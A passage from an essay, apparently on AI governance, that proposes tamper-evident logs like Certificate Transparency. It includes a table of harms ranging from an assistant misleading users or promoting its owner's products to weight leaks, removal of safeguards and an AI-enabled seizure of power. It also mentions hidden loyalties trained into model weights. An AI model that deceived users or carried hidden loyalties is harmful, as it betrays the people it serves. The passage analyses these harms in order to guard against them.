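An assistant that misleads 10,000 people a day would mislead 70,000 in total if outsiders noticed after five days and got it fixed in two more. If nobody noticed for six months, the total would be about 1.8 million. A log is most valuable in cases like this, where it shortens the time before anyone notices and much of the harm can still be prevented.

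Other harms are over too quickly:

| Harm | Time it might take | What a log could still do |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant promotes its owner's products or opinions | Months | Stop most of it |
| A faulty system refuses people benefits | Months, though each refusal hurts at once | Protect later applicants and help earlier ones claim compensation |
| An asylum seeker is deported because of a faulty risk score | Days | Help to prove the mistake |
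| An insider gives a model's weights to outsiders | Hours | Show who approved the access |
| A government uses an unrestricted model for a cyberattack | Hours | Show who removed the restrictions |
| A small group uses AI to seize power | Possibly days | Perhaps nothing, if the group then controls the courts |

The times are rough guesses, and the log helps in each case only if somebody made an entry.

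To prevent the faster harms, reviewers have to check a change before it takes effect. The machines could apply a new safeguard immediately but wait two weeks before removing one or granting access to an unrestricted model, so that reviewers had time to object. CT's designers rejected a waiting period because it would have delayed every certificate on the web, but an AI company removes important safeguards much less often than certificate authorities issue certificates. The wait would not help against a bias or hidden loyalty that somebody had trained into the weights months earlier if the reviewers' tests had missed it.
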